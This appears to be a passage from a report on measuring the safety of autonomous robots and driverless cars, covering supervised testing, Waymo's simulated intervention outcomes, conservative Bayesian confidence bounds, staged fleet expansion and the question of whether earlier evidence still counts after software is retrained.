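where $t$ is the time needed to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of attempted catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. That was affordable only because the untrained program attempted a catastrophe so often. Once it had learned to avoid them, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. For a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers estimate at least a year.

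The hospital would face the same problem on a larger scale. Robots that just meet its limit make one harmful error in 10,000 trips, so collecting 120 examples would take 1.2 million trips, or more than 16 years. Saunders and colleagues suggest having the program seek out catastrophes early or calling the person only when danger is near. Seeking out catastrophes is unsuitable for a hospital unless it happens in a simulator, and calling the person only when danger is near requires software that never fails to recognise a new danger.

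Later methods learn more from each correction, for instance by treating the moment a person steps in as a penalty. But according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training physical robots, these methods generally still leave the person to watch, decide when to step in and make the correction. The paper's method gives those tasks to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup. That saves labour, but the person then sees even fewer errors and has more reason to stop paying attention.

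### What an intervention hides

A supervised test can still measure the robots' own error rate if the hospital counts the errors the supervisor caught as well as those that did harm. If 30,000 supervised trips passed with no error of either kind, the bound of one in 10,000 would apply to the robots even without the supervisor. An unsupervised test would need the same number of trips, but with much more risk to patients and visitors.

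The difficulty is that an intervention hides what would have happened without it. If a porter grabs a robot a yard from a visitor, nobody knows whether the robot was about to stop. Let $f$ be the rate at which the supervisor steps in needlessly. Then

$$\text{intervention rate} = e\,c + f$$

Suppose the robots err once in 1,000 trips, and the supervisor catches 95% of their errors but also steps in needlessly on one trip in 50. The intervention rate is about 2.1%, and nearly all of the interventions are needless. If the supervisor tires and catches only half of the errors, the rate falls slightly, to 2.05%, while harm becomes ten times as common. Anyone who took fewer interventions as a sign of progress would wrongly conclude that safety had improved. A company judged by its intervention rate would also have a reason to tell its supervisors to wait longer before stepping in.

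Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, estimates the missing outcomes by simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the company does this after an operator takes over from the software:

1. It gives the driving software the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from just before the operator took over, and simulates what the software would have done next.
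2. It checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved in response.
4. If the two still touch, it estimates how severe the impact would have been.

The third step is necessary because other people reacted to what the operator did. Suppose the software starts slowing for a pedestrian, but the operator speeds up again after seeing that the pedestrian isn't going to cross. The driver behind has no need to brake. Replaying that driver's recorded movement against a car that kept slowing would produce a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

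Waymo ran the simulations with the software version that was driving at the time. A newer version had already learned from these interventions, so using it could have made the results misleadingly good. For the same reason, the hospital could not fairly test its retrained robots on the corrections it had used to retrain them.

Schwall and colleagues' data cover 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven without them up to September 2020. They count 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Eight contacts were serious enough to set off an airbag in either vehicle, and five of these, including the most severe, were simulated. Counting only actual collisions would therefore have missed more than half of the contacts and most of the serious ones.

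Two of the 29 simulated contacts were real collisions that would have been worse if the operator had not taken over. The operators therefore prevented 27 contacts altogether, while 19 happened despite their presence, so they prevented about 59%. This figure is not the $c$ in the formula, because in most of the 19 another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an operator could hardly have prevented. Nearly all 47 contacts involved a mistake or traffic violation by someone else.

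The results also show that a raw count of interventions reveals little. In more than 99.9% of operator takeovers, there was no contact in simulation. Some of these may have been near misses or poor driving, but counting every intervention as a collision would overstate collisions more than a thousandfold. Waymo's paper counts every time the automated mode ends, whereas some California regulations count only certain safety-related cases, so the two rates are not comparable.

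Simulating the few seconds after an intervention is easier than simulating a whole trip, since everything before the intervention really happened. But the outcome still depends on the modelled reactions. Waymo's published results use a single response for each situation, although real drivers' reactions vary, partly because some are looking at their phones. Schwall and colleagues concede that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some situations simulated without a collision might have ended in one. The models are also Waymo's own, so outsiders can't easily check them.

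Such mistakes distort the error rate in the same way as unreported errors. Waymo found no contact, actual or simulated, that was likely to cause severe injuries. If the simulations are right, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one such contact per 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues consider the mileage too small for conclusions about severe crashes. According to a companion document, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company does not rely on driving or simulation alone to decide whether its cars are ready. It also uses closed tracks to check that the simulator correctly reproduces things like hard braking.

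### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Even after someone has judged every intervention, the log may record only that the system failed, not how. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that its robots are good, meaning that they never hit anyone and deliver to the wrong ward once in 20,000 trips. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they are bad, meaning that they make a harmful error once in 2,000 trips and half of those errors are collisions. The robots then make 10,000 trips with one harmful error.

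If the log records one error but not its type, the hospital's confidence that the robots are good rises from 90% to about 99%, because bad robots would probably have made more than one. But if the error was a collision, that confidence should fall to zero, because good robots never hit anyone.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that cautious statistics do not solve this problem. It considers a safety monitor in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. The assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference, the deliberately pessimistic method described earlier.

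In their example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants to be 95% sure of an upper limit on its failure rate. As long as the monitor never fails, the type of failure makes no difference to the number of decisions needed. If it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs roughly 10 trillion more decisions without a failure to be 95% sure again. An assessor who doesn't know the type calculates that about a thousandth as many would be enough.

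That comparison assumes that each type of failure has some tiny minimum probability. Without this assumption, an assessor who knows the type of failure can never regain the lost confidence. As in the hospital example, all the assessor's trust might have rested on the monitor being unable to fail in this particular way, and one such failure would disprove that.

The pessimistic method's result is therefore conservative only relative to the data it is given. For logs that don't record the type of each failure, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and reporting the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two needless interventions, two missed dangers, or one of each. This approach is safe but may be useless, because the lowest confidence can be zero.

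Salako and Muhammad's numbers come from invented scenarios, so the thousandfold gap is not an estimate for any real car. The failure rates are also far lower than any the hospital would need. But recording the type of each failure takes the hospital little effort, and the example suggests doing so from the first trip. The hospital can't always be certain of the type. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to decide whether braking was necessary, and Salako and Muhammad cite Waymo's simulations as one way to do this. Their own analysis assumes these judgements are correct.

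### Removing the supervisor

If a system's error rate is $e$ and its supervisor catches a fraction $c$ of the errors, removing the supervisor raises the harm rate from $e(1-c)$ to $e$. If the supervisor was catching 95% of errors, harm becomes 20 times as common, although the system has not changed. The better the supervisor was, the less useful the harm rate during the test is for predicting the harm rate afterwards.

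Tesla's software now drives some cars with human supervision and others without it. Customers still have to supervise it in their cars, so their 10 billion miles reflect the car and the driver together. Outsiders can't tell from that total how the car would do alone unless they also know how often drivers prevented a crash.

The 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles that Tesla had claimed by July 2026 measure the car alone, but there are few of them. Even if "zero notable incidents" meant no crash that people would normally report to the police, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate would be one per 127,000 miles. The human rate in the RAND report was one per 526,000 miles, so average drivers would have had about an even chance of covering the same distance without a reported crash.

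## Widening operation in stages, and what driverless fleets have shown

A hospital that wants to remove the supervisor can let a few robots work alone and add more as long as nothing goes wrong, instead of removing supervision from all 200 trips a day at once. Developers of driverless cars commonly use this approach, called staged operation. The reasoning is that a little confidence justifies a little operation, and a clean record then justifies more. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and calculate how much more operation a clean record justifies.

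To decide about the next three months, the hospital needs to know only how likely a mishap is in those three months, not the lifetime error rate. The *confidence horizon* is the amount of further operation for which the probability of a mishap stays below an agreed limit, such as 5%. The hospital expands the service only as far as the horizon allows, and operating without mishaps extends the horizon.

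### A simple case of conservative Bayesian inference

Suppose a mishap means that a robot injures someone badly enough to need treatment. The robots have a simple emergency stop that engineers have checked thoroughly, and this makes the hospital 90% sure that no flaw in the design could ever cause such an injury. Call this prior confidence $t$. With probability $1-t$ there is a flaw, which causes a mishap on each trip with some unknown probability $x$. After $n$ clean trips, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the next $m$ trips will also be clean:

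$$\frac{t+(1-t)(1-x)^{n+m}}{t+(1-t)(1-x)^{n}}$$

A standard Bayesian analysis would now require the hospital to say how likely each possible value of $x$ is, which it has no good way of knowing. Conservative Bayesian inference instead uses the value of $x$ that gives the lowest result. Spreading probability over several values can't give a lower result than the single worst value, so the true answer is at least this minimum.

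The worst flaw causes mishaps at an intermediate rate. The clean trips would almost certainly have exposed a very frequent flaw, and a very rare one would be unlikely to cause a mishap in the next $m$ trips. Suppose $t = 0.9$ and $n$ and $m$ are both 6,000 trips, or 30 days of full service. The worst flaw then causes a mishap about once in 8,300 trips. Robots with that flaw had a 49% chance of a clean first month, so the clean month reduces the hospital's doubt from 10% to 5.1%. Such robots have a 51% chance of a mishap in the second month. The overall chance of a mishap that month is therefore at most 51% of 5.1%, or 2.6%, and the probability of a clean month is at least 97.4%.

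The result depends almost entirely on $t$ and the ratio of $m$ to $n$. The table gives the lowest possible probability of a further clean stretch.

| Prior confidence that there is no flaw | Next stretch as long as the clean record | Next stretch nine times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 16.3% |

Bishop and colleagues give 94% for a prior confidence of 90% and a stretch five times as long as the record, which matches the result of the formula above.

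Before the first trip, the hospital can rely only on its prior 90% confidence that there is no flaw, because the worst flaw would cause a mishap immediately. A hospital that insists on 95% therefore can't start on this basis. It has to accept a higher risk for the first stretch, or get its first clean trips under supervision and count every error the supervisor catches. But if its 90% confidence is justified, the probability of any mishap over the robots' whole life is at most 10%, however many stages there are.

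### How fast a fleet can grow

For a given prior confidence and a given limit on risk, the horizon is a fixed multiple $k$ of the clean record. A hospital that is 90% sure beforehand and wants 95% confidence in each new stretch has a $k$ of 3. It could proceed like this:

1. The robots make 20 trips a day for 30 days, or 600 trips, on the strength of the prior confidence alone.
2. If these are clean, the horizon is 1,800 trips, enough for 60 trips a day over the next 30 days.
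3. The record is now 2,400 trips and the horizon 7,200, enough for the full 200 trips a day over 36 days.
4. After those 36 days, the horizon is 28,800 trips, or 144 days of full service.

The robots would be in full service after two months. The rule-of-three test would take 150 days at full scale, but it supports a different claim and needs no prior confidence.

Bishop and colleagues give a similar example for driverless cars. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. The assessor is 80% sure that the cars have at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that each stretch will be free of accidents, so $k$ is again 3. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, the cars have then completed 13 car-months and the horizon is 39, so the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. The example treats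 the small permitted accident rate as zero, which Bishop and colleagues consider acceptable only for about the first 100 car-months, or a million kilometres.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. With $k = 5$ and a constant fleet, two clean months are enough to cover the other ten months of a one-year pilot. Now suppose that a factory adds the same number of vehicles every month. The total amount of driving then grows with the square of time. If $T$ is the time since production began and $h$ is the horizon in calendar time, $(T+h)^2 = (k+1)\,T^2$, and so

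$$h = (\sqrt{k+1}-1)\,T$$

For $k = 5$, if the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month, one clean year covers about the next 17 months, whatever that number is. If the fleet stayed constant, it would cover the next five years.

A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In another example from the paper, five vehicles work in a restricted area for two years, after which ten new vehicles join them every month. The two clean years would have covered the original five vehicles for another ten years, but they cover the growing fleet for only ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. For a fleet that has grown steadily for five years, quadrupling production cuts the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5, and the horizon doesn't recover until the eighth year.

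These calculations assume that the system and its operating conditions stay the same, but widening operation usually adds new places. Bishop and colleagues point out that a single test car can't sample all the regions in which a future fleet will drive. So the hospital would have to spread its first 20 daily trips over all the wards and times of day that the full service will cover. Retraining also breaks the assumption, unless the hospital can show that each new version is at least as safe as the last.

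Another weakness is that a single mishap reduces the confidence to zero, because it disproves the claim that there is no flaw. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on. If a car that should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres has one in the first 100,000, something is probably wrong. But a car that exactly meets such a target has a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance in its first 70 million. An accident in that range could be bad luck or a sign of an unsafe car, and Bishop and colleagues concede that their method can't yet distinguish the two. They recommend the method for the early months of a car meant for public roads, or for the whole life of a small fleet with a narrow task.

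Few people would believe that a complex machine-learning system has no flaws. An assessor can instead claim that its error rate is probably below some very small number, but then the predicted error rate never falls below that number. If the assessor starts from one mishap in 1,000 trips, the prediction is still one in 1,000 after a billion clean trips. To avoid this, the developer has to keep improving the other evidence, for example with more simulation, while the fleet operates.

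### Fewer miles for an assessor who is already confident

Confidence in a car's safety before road testing can also reduce the mileage required in the RAND report. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) considers an assessor who is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car causes at most one hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. To become 95% sure that the car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million in the RAND report.

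The worst case here is that the assessor's remaining 10% of doubt is about cars only just worse than human drivers, since clean driving takes longest to rule those out. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence, $p$ the human death rate and $\varepsilon$ the developer's goal of a hundredth of it. The formula in the paper then simplifies to

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)$$

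| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The method doesn't always save miles. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that the goal has been met needs far more miles than RAND's figure, and one who starts out 50% confident needs almost the same number. For the hospital's target of one error in 10,000 trips, an assessor who is 90% sure that the robots are a hundred times better would need about 7,500 error-free trips, which would take 38 days instead of 150.

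The savings disappear after a single death. Under the paper's assumption that no car could do better than one death in $10^{15}$ miles, the same method then requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. The pessimistic assumption is now that a good car would be almost perfect, so a death is very strong evidence that this car isn't a good one.

The worst case depends on the question. For the next month's trips, it was a flaw that causes a mishap every 8,300 trips, whereas for the death rate, it was a car slightly worse than the human average. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, an extended version of the 2019 paper, warns that an assessor who uses the worst case for one question to answer another will get an overly optimistic result, even though it looks cautious.

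### Whether the prior does all the work

The last row of the table suggests the objection that most of the assessor's final confidence comes from what they believed before the road test. An assessor who is 95% sure at the start needs no road test, and one who is 90% sure needs 69 million miles to reach 95%. The prior claim is also much stronger than the conclusion, since the assessor has to believe that the car is a hundred times safer than people in order to show that it is no worse than people.

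Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, who developed the method, acknowledge this in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), a preprint of the paper on staged growth. They write that proving such low accident rates would take prior confidence so strong that few people would find the argument believable, especially for machine learning. They also give examples of expensive, carefully checked software that turned out to be bad. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control software was certain to destroy the rocket.

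The first of their three replies is that their method "does not create evidence out of thin air" but makes clear how much an assessor relies on the prior. Someone who picks a convenient prior distribution from a textbook relies on it just as much but doesn't notice.

They also reply that modest claims require less prior confidence. The table shows how confident an assessor must be beforehand to reach 95% confidence in the next stretch of operation.

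| Length of the next stretch, compared with the clean record | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% |
| One half | 72% |
| The same | 82% |
| Five times | 92% |
| 100 times | 95% |

In the last row, the record adds almost nothing. In the first, it does most of the work.

Finally, they argue that anyone who puts a system into use must already have some confidence in it, and may as well state how much. Part of that confidence could come from a simple safety monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close. Engineers can check the monitor by conventional methods and look up how often similar programs proved faulty after passing similar checks.

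These replies are convincing for short steps. If the hospital enlarges its service by a fifth of the existing record each time, even a sceptic who gives the robots a 50% chance of being flawless can accept each step. The replies are less convincing for the 69 million miles. Bishop and colleagues say that a simple monitor can't handle everything that happens in traffic, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* acknowledges that justifying such strong prior beliefs "requires investigation". The 69 million figure shows how useful good prior evidence would be, but no company can claim to need only that many miles until somebody can justify those beliefs.

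### Waymo's record

Waymo has widened its driverless service in stages. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

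Over that distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for average human drivers, or about three instead of about 58. Chance plays a large part in a count that small, but even the upper end of the usual 95% interval, 8.8 crashes, would be 85% below the benchmark. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 180 instead of about 1,020. Nearly half of those 180 were rear-end crashes, where the reduction was only 48%.

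Waymo's own researchers had published an earlier version of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Serious-injury crashes were 85% less common than among human drivers, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The largest difference was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

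The fleet drove 214.6 million more miles in the following 17 months, 3.8 times its total up to then. Suppose that in January 2025 an assessor had been 90% sure that the software would never cause a death, and that it had caused none so far. By the formula for confidence bootstrapping, the chance of no deaths in the next 214.6 million miles was then at least 94.6%. Waymo therefore grew at about the fastest pace that such an assessor would have accepted if they required a 95% chance. This calculation ignores new cities and new software.

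The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Companies had reported even minor scrapes, so the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% qualified, including 64 that involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

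The two sets of results differ considerably between cities.

| City | Waymo's page: crashes with any injury | Teoh and colleagues: crashes a person would report |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The Austin exception is probably not important, since Waymo had only just started there and the sample was small. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction across the four cities, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement is reassuring because the researchers were outside the company and used their own method. The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain, and some of it may come from the choice of benchmark.

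### Choosing the human benchmark

Waymo's cars had similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. The human benchmarks were 6.71 and 1.95. The larger reduction in San Francisco is therefore almost entirely due to its benchmark, which is more than three times as high as Phoenix's. Waymo calculates the benchmarks from police records for the same counties and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. This is fairer than using a national average, but it makes the result depend on a model of where crashes happen.

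The benchmark for injury crashes also allows for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction would be roughly 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may vary by city. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything biases those comparisons against its cars.

Comparisons can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the right figure for comparison. The RAND report uses crashes per mile, which makes human drivers look better than they were. At the higher rate, average drivers would have had about a 29% chance, rather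 than an even chance, of matching Tesla's 380,000 robotaxi miles without a reported crash.

People may also disagree about which drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo uses the average of all drivers in the area, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether replacing average drivers would reduce crashes. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a stricter one, but nobody can calculate the crash rate of such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparing Waymo only with drivers of newer cars seems to make little difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

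The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo still has few miles, and none of the cities has much snow. The record is at best indirect evidence for a new city with icy roads.

### Why 271 million miles don't meet the RAND condition

The RAND report's figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. So although Waymo's total is only slightly below that figure, the company is not close to showing that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers on that basis.

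In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other cars. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash in the United States involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and reported that the Waymo was not being blamed. Boing Boing reported another fatal crash, in Tempe, in September 2025. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, the Texas lawyer Reyes (2026) also counts three fatal crashes up to August 2026 and describes their causes as unproven.

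The Dallas crash came after the mileage count ended, which leaves at least two deaths in 271.3 million miles. The 95% upper bound is then about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate in the RAND report. To bring the bound down to that rate, the cars would need to drive about 578 million miles in total with only two deaths. This doesn't suggest that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than people, since the human rate would predict three deaths over the miles driven so far, but the numbers are too small to show a difference. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to analyse deaths separately.

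If we counted only deaths that the software caused, we would also have to lower the human rate, which includes every road death regardless of fault. With no such deaths, the upper bound for the software would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate before that adjustment. Serious-injury crashes provide better, though indirect, evidence about deaths. They are much rarer for driverless cars than for human drivers, and it would be surprising if deaths were not rarer too.

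Waymo's page also combines the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them by version would leave too few miles for each. About 79% of the miles were driven after January 2025, so the average mostly reflects recent versions. As with the retrained robots, though, the average could hide a new version that was much worse.

Crash rates can also miss errors that appear only when a service expands. During the 2025–26 school year, Austin's school district reported several Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises federal investigators' findings on one case in January. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed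 the bus, and nobody was hurt. The incident does not raise Waymo's crash rate, although a child could have been crossing. It also shows that "driverless" cars can depend on remote assistants, so the cars' safety record partly reflects the assistants' performance.

Outsiders can't do even this much for other companies, which have to report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

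### Cruise in 2023

A single crash stopped the expansion of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

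On 24 October, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the footage of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Within days the company stopped driverless operation nationwide. In 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

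On one reading, Cruise expanded faster than its evidence justified. Its software responded dangerously after a collision, and neither the company nor the regulators had discovered this before the regulators allowed full service in a dense city. On another reading, the main failure was in disclosure. A human driver caused the first impact, the software fault was specific, and Cruise changed the software in a recall the following month. Regulators might have settled for that correction if Cruise had told them everything at once.

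Cruise's crash record isn't enough to settle which of these readings is right. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 crashes involving its cars that a human driver would have reported to the police, but they couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. Both readings could be right, since better testing might have revealed the fault and honest reporting would have limited the consequences. Staged operation depends on both good testing and honest reporting. Under the rule Bishop and colleagues propose, the confidence horizon would have dropped to zero on 2 October, but a regulator can apply that rule only if it learns what happened, and Cruise kept its permits for another 22 days.

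## Whether earlier evidence still counts after retraining

Every change to a system's software, including the correction Cruise made after the San Francisco crash, creates a version with no record of its own. The hospital has this problem each time the supplier retrains the robots. If version 1 has a clean record, the hospital can ignore that record and test version 2 from the beginning, or count part of the record because the change probably did no harm. It can also approve the supplier's retraining procedure rather than approving each version separately, or let the robots learn continuously and rely on training to correct errors soon after they appear.

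### Testing every version from the beginning

Suppose the hospital ignores the old record and gives each version its own test of 30,000 trips. A version just over the limit of one harmful error in 10,000 trips has a 5% chance of passing. If the supplier submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. To keep the chance of any false approval below 5%, the hospital has to divide the 5% among all the versions.

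It could allow update $k$ a chance of $0.05/2^k$, which is 2.5% for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and so on. However many updates there are, these shares never add up to more than 5%. The number of clean trips that update $k$ needs is then

$$n_k = \frac{\ln(2^k/0.05)}{0.0001} \approx 30{,}000 + 6{,}930\,k$$

The first update needs about 36,900 clean trips, or 184 days at 200 trips a day. The tenth needs about 99,300, or 16 months.

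Later tests are so long because the allowance halves each time. Other ways of dividing it cost less.

| Chance of false approval allowed for update $k$ | Clean trips, 1st update | 10th update | 100th update |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5\%/2^k$ | 36,900 | 99,300 | 723,000 |
| $5\%/(k(k+1))$ | 36,900 | 77,000 | 122,000 |
| 0.5% each, for at most ten updates | 53,000 | 53,000 | none allowed |
| 5% each, but no more updates after the first failure | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

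The last rule, which statisticians call fixed-sequence testing, keeps the overall chance of approving a bad version at 5%. The hospital can't approve any bad version unless the first bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is 5%. If that version fails, the hospital keeps the last approved version and accepts no more updates. But the rule is hard on good suppliers. Robots ten times better than the target pass a 30,000-trip test 74% of the time, so ten such versions in a row would all pass only 5% of the time.

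None of these rules helps a supplier that retrains every 30 days, since even the shortest test takes 150 days.

### Counting part of the old record

The international safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They think one could reasonably call this rule too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but this is rare, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is hard to say how much less.

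Their answer starts from the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of this. For each version taken separately, it is also 90% sure that the version makes at most one harmful error in a million trips, a hundredth of the limit. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit these three statements, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the least favourable one, which for the hospital consists of four cases. The table shows how their probabilities change as version 1 completes clean trips, before version 2 has made any.

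| Version 1 | Version 2 | At the start | After 46,000 clean trips | After a million clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One error in a million trips | One error in a million trips | 85% | 94.1% | 86.2% |
| Just over the limit | Just over the limit | 5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Practically perfect | Just over the limit | 5% | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Fails on every trip | One error in a million trips | 5% | 0% | 0% |

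Version 1's clean trips soon make the second case very unlikely, which raises confidence in version 2. But they aren't evidence against the third case, in which version 1 is practically perfect and the update made it worse. After a million clean trips, an error rate of one in a million trips begins to look less likely for version 1 than a rate of practically zero, so the third case becomes more probable and confidence in version 2 falls.

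Without any record for version 1, version 2 would need about 7,500 clean trips for 95% confidence, as in the earlier calculation. By the paper's formula, 6,000 clean trips by version 1, one month's work, reduce this to 5,600. Version 2 could make those in 28 days, just before the next version replaces it. The old record helps most at about 46,000 trips, when version 2 needs only 1,700 of its own. After 300,000 old trips the requirement is back up to 4,200, and after a million it is 11,200, more than with no old record. In the paper's own example, an assessor wants to know a driverless car's rate of fatal accidents after it moves to a new city. With the same beliefs, the record from the old city is most useful at about 460 million miles.

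A very short old record also slightly raises the number of trips required. A single clean trip by version 1 rules out the fourth case, in which version 2 is excellent, and so raises the number from 7,500 to about 8,100.

It seems odd that a longer clean record can reduce confidence. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to the belief behind this result, that if the old version is extremely good, the new one must be just bad enough to fail. They agree that experience would not usually support this belief. But none of the hospital's three statements rules it out, so a hospital that rejects it has to explain why. It might argue, for example, that an update is equally likely to be harmless however good the old version was. Salako and colleagues tested a weaker form of this assumption. It increased confidence when the old record was moderately long, but a long enough record still reduced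 confidence. They also warn assessors not to choose a belief because it gives the most favourable result.

### Where confidence in an update could come from

A small change in the hospital's confidence that the update did no harm can greatly change how much testing version 2 needs. If the hospital is 97% sure instead of 95%, about 15,400 clean trips by version 1 are enough, and version 2 needs no test of its own. If it is only 80% sure, version 1's record doesn't help, however long it is, and version 2 needs at least 8,700 clean trips of its own. The hospital therefore needs good reasons for the figure it chooses.

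Salako and colleagues give several examples of what such a belief could rest on. The strongest is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. If the monitor can only prevent failures, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so its error rate can't be higher, even though nobody knows either rate. Correcting a known fault gives weaker support, because corrections sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor's confidence should depend on how often similar corrections have made similar systems less reliable.

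Retraining fits neither example well. When a programmer corrects a fault in ordinary software, most of the program stays the same, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the new data. For example, a version that handles beds better may handle wheelchairs worse. The supplier could instead use its own history of updates to estimate how often retraining makes the robots worse. By the rule of three, showing that this happens in at most 5% of updates would take 60 updates without a bad one, or five years of monthly retraining. The supplier would also have to measure each version's error rate precisely enough to tell whether the robots had become worse, which is the measurement it was trying to avoid. Less serious errors are easier to count, but an update can reduce those and still increase serious ones.

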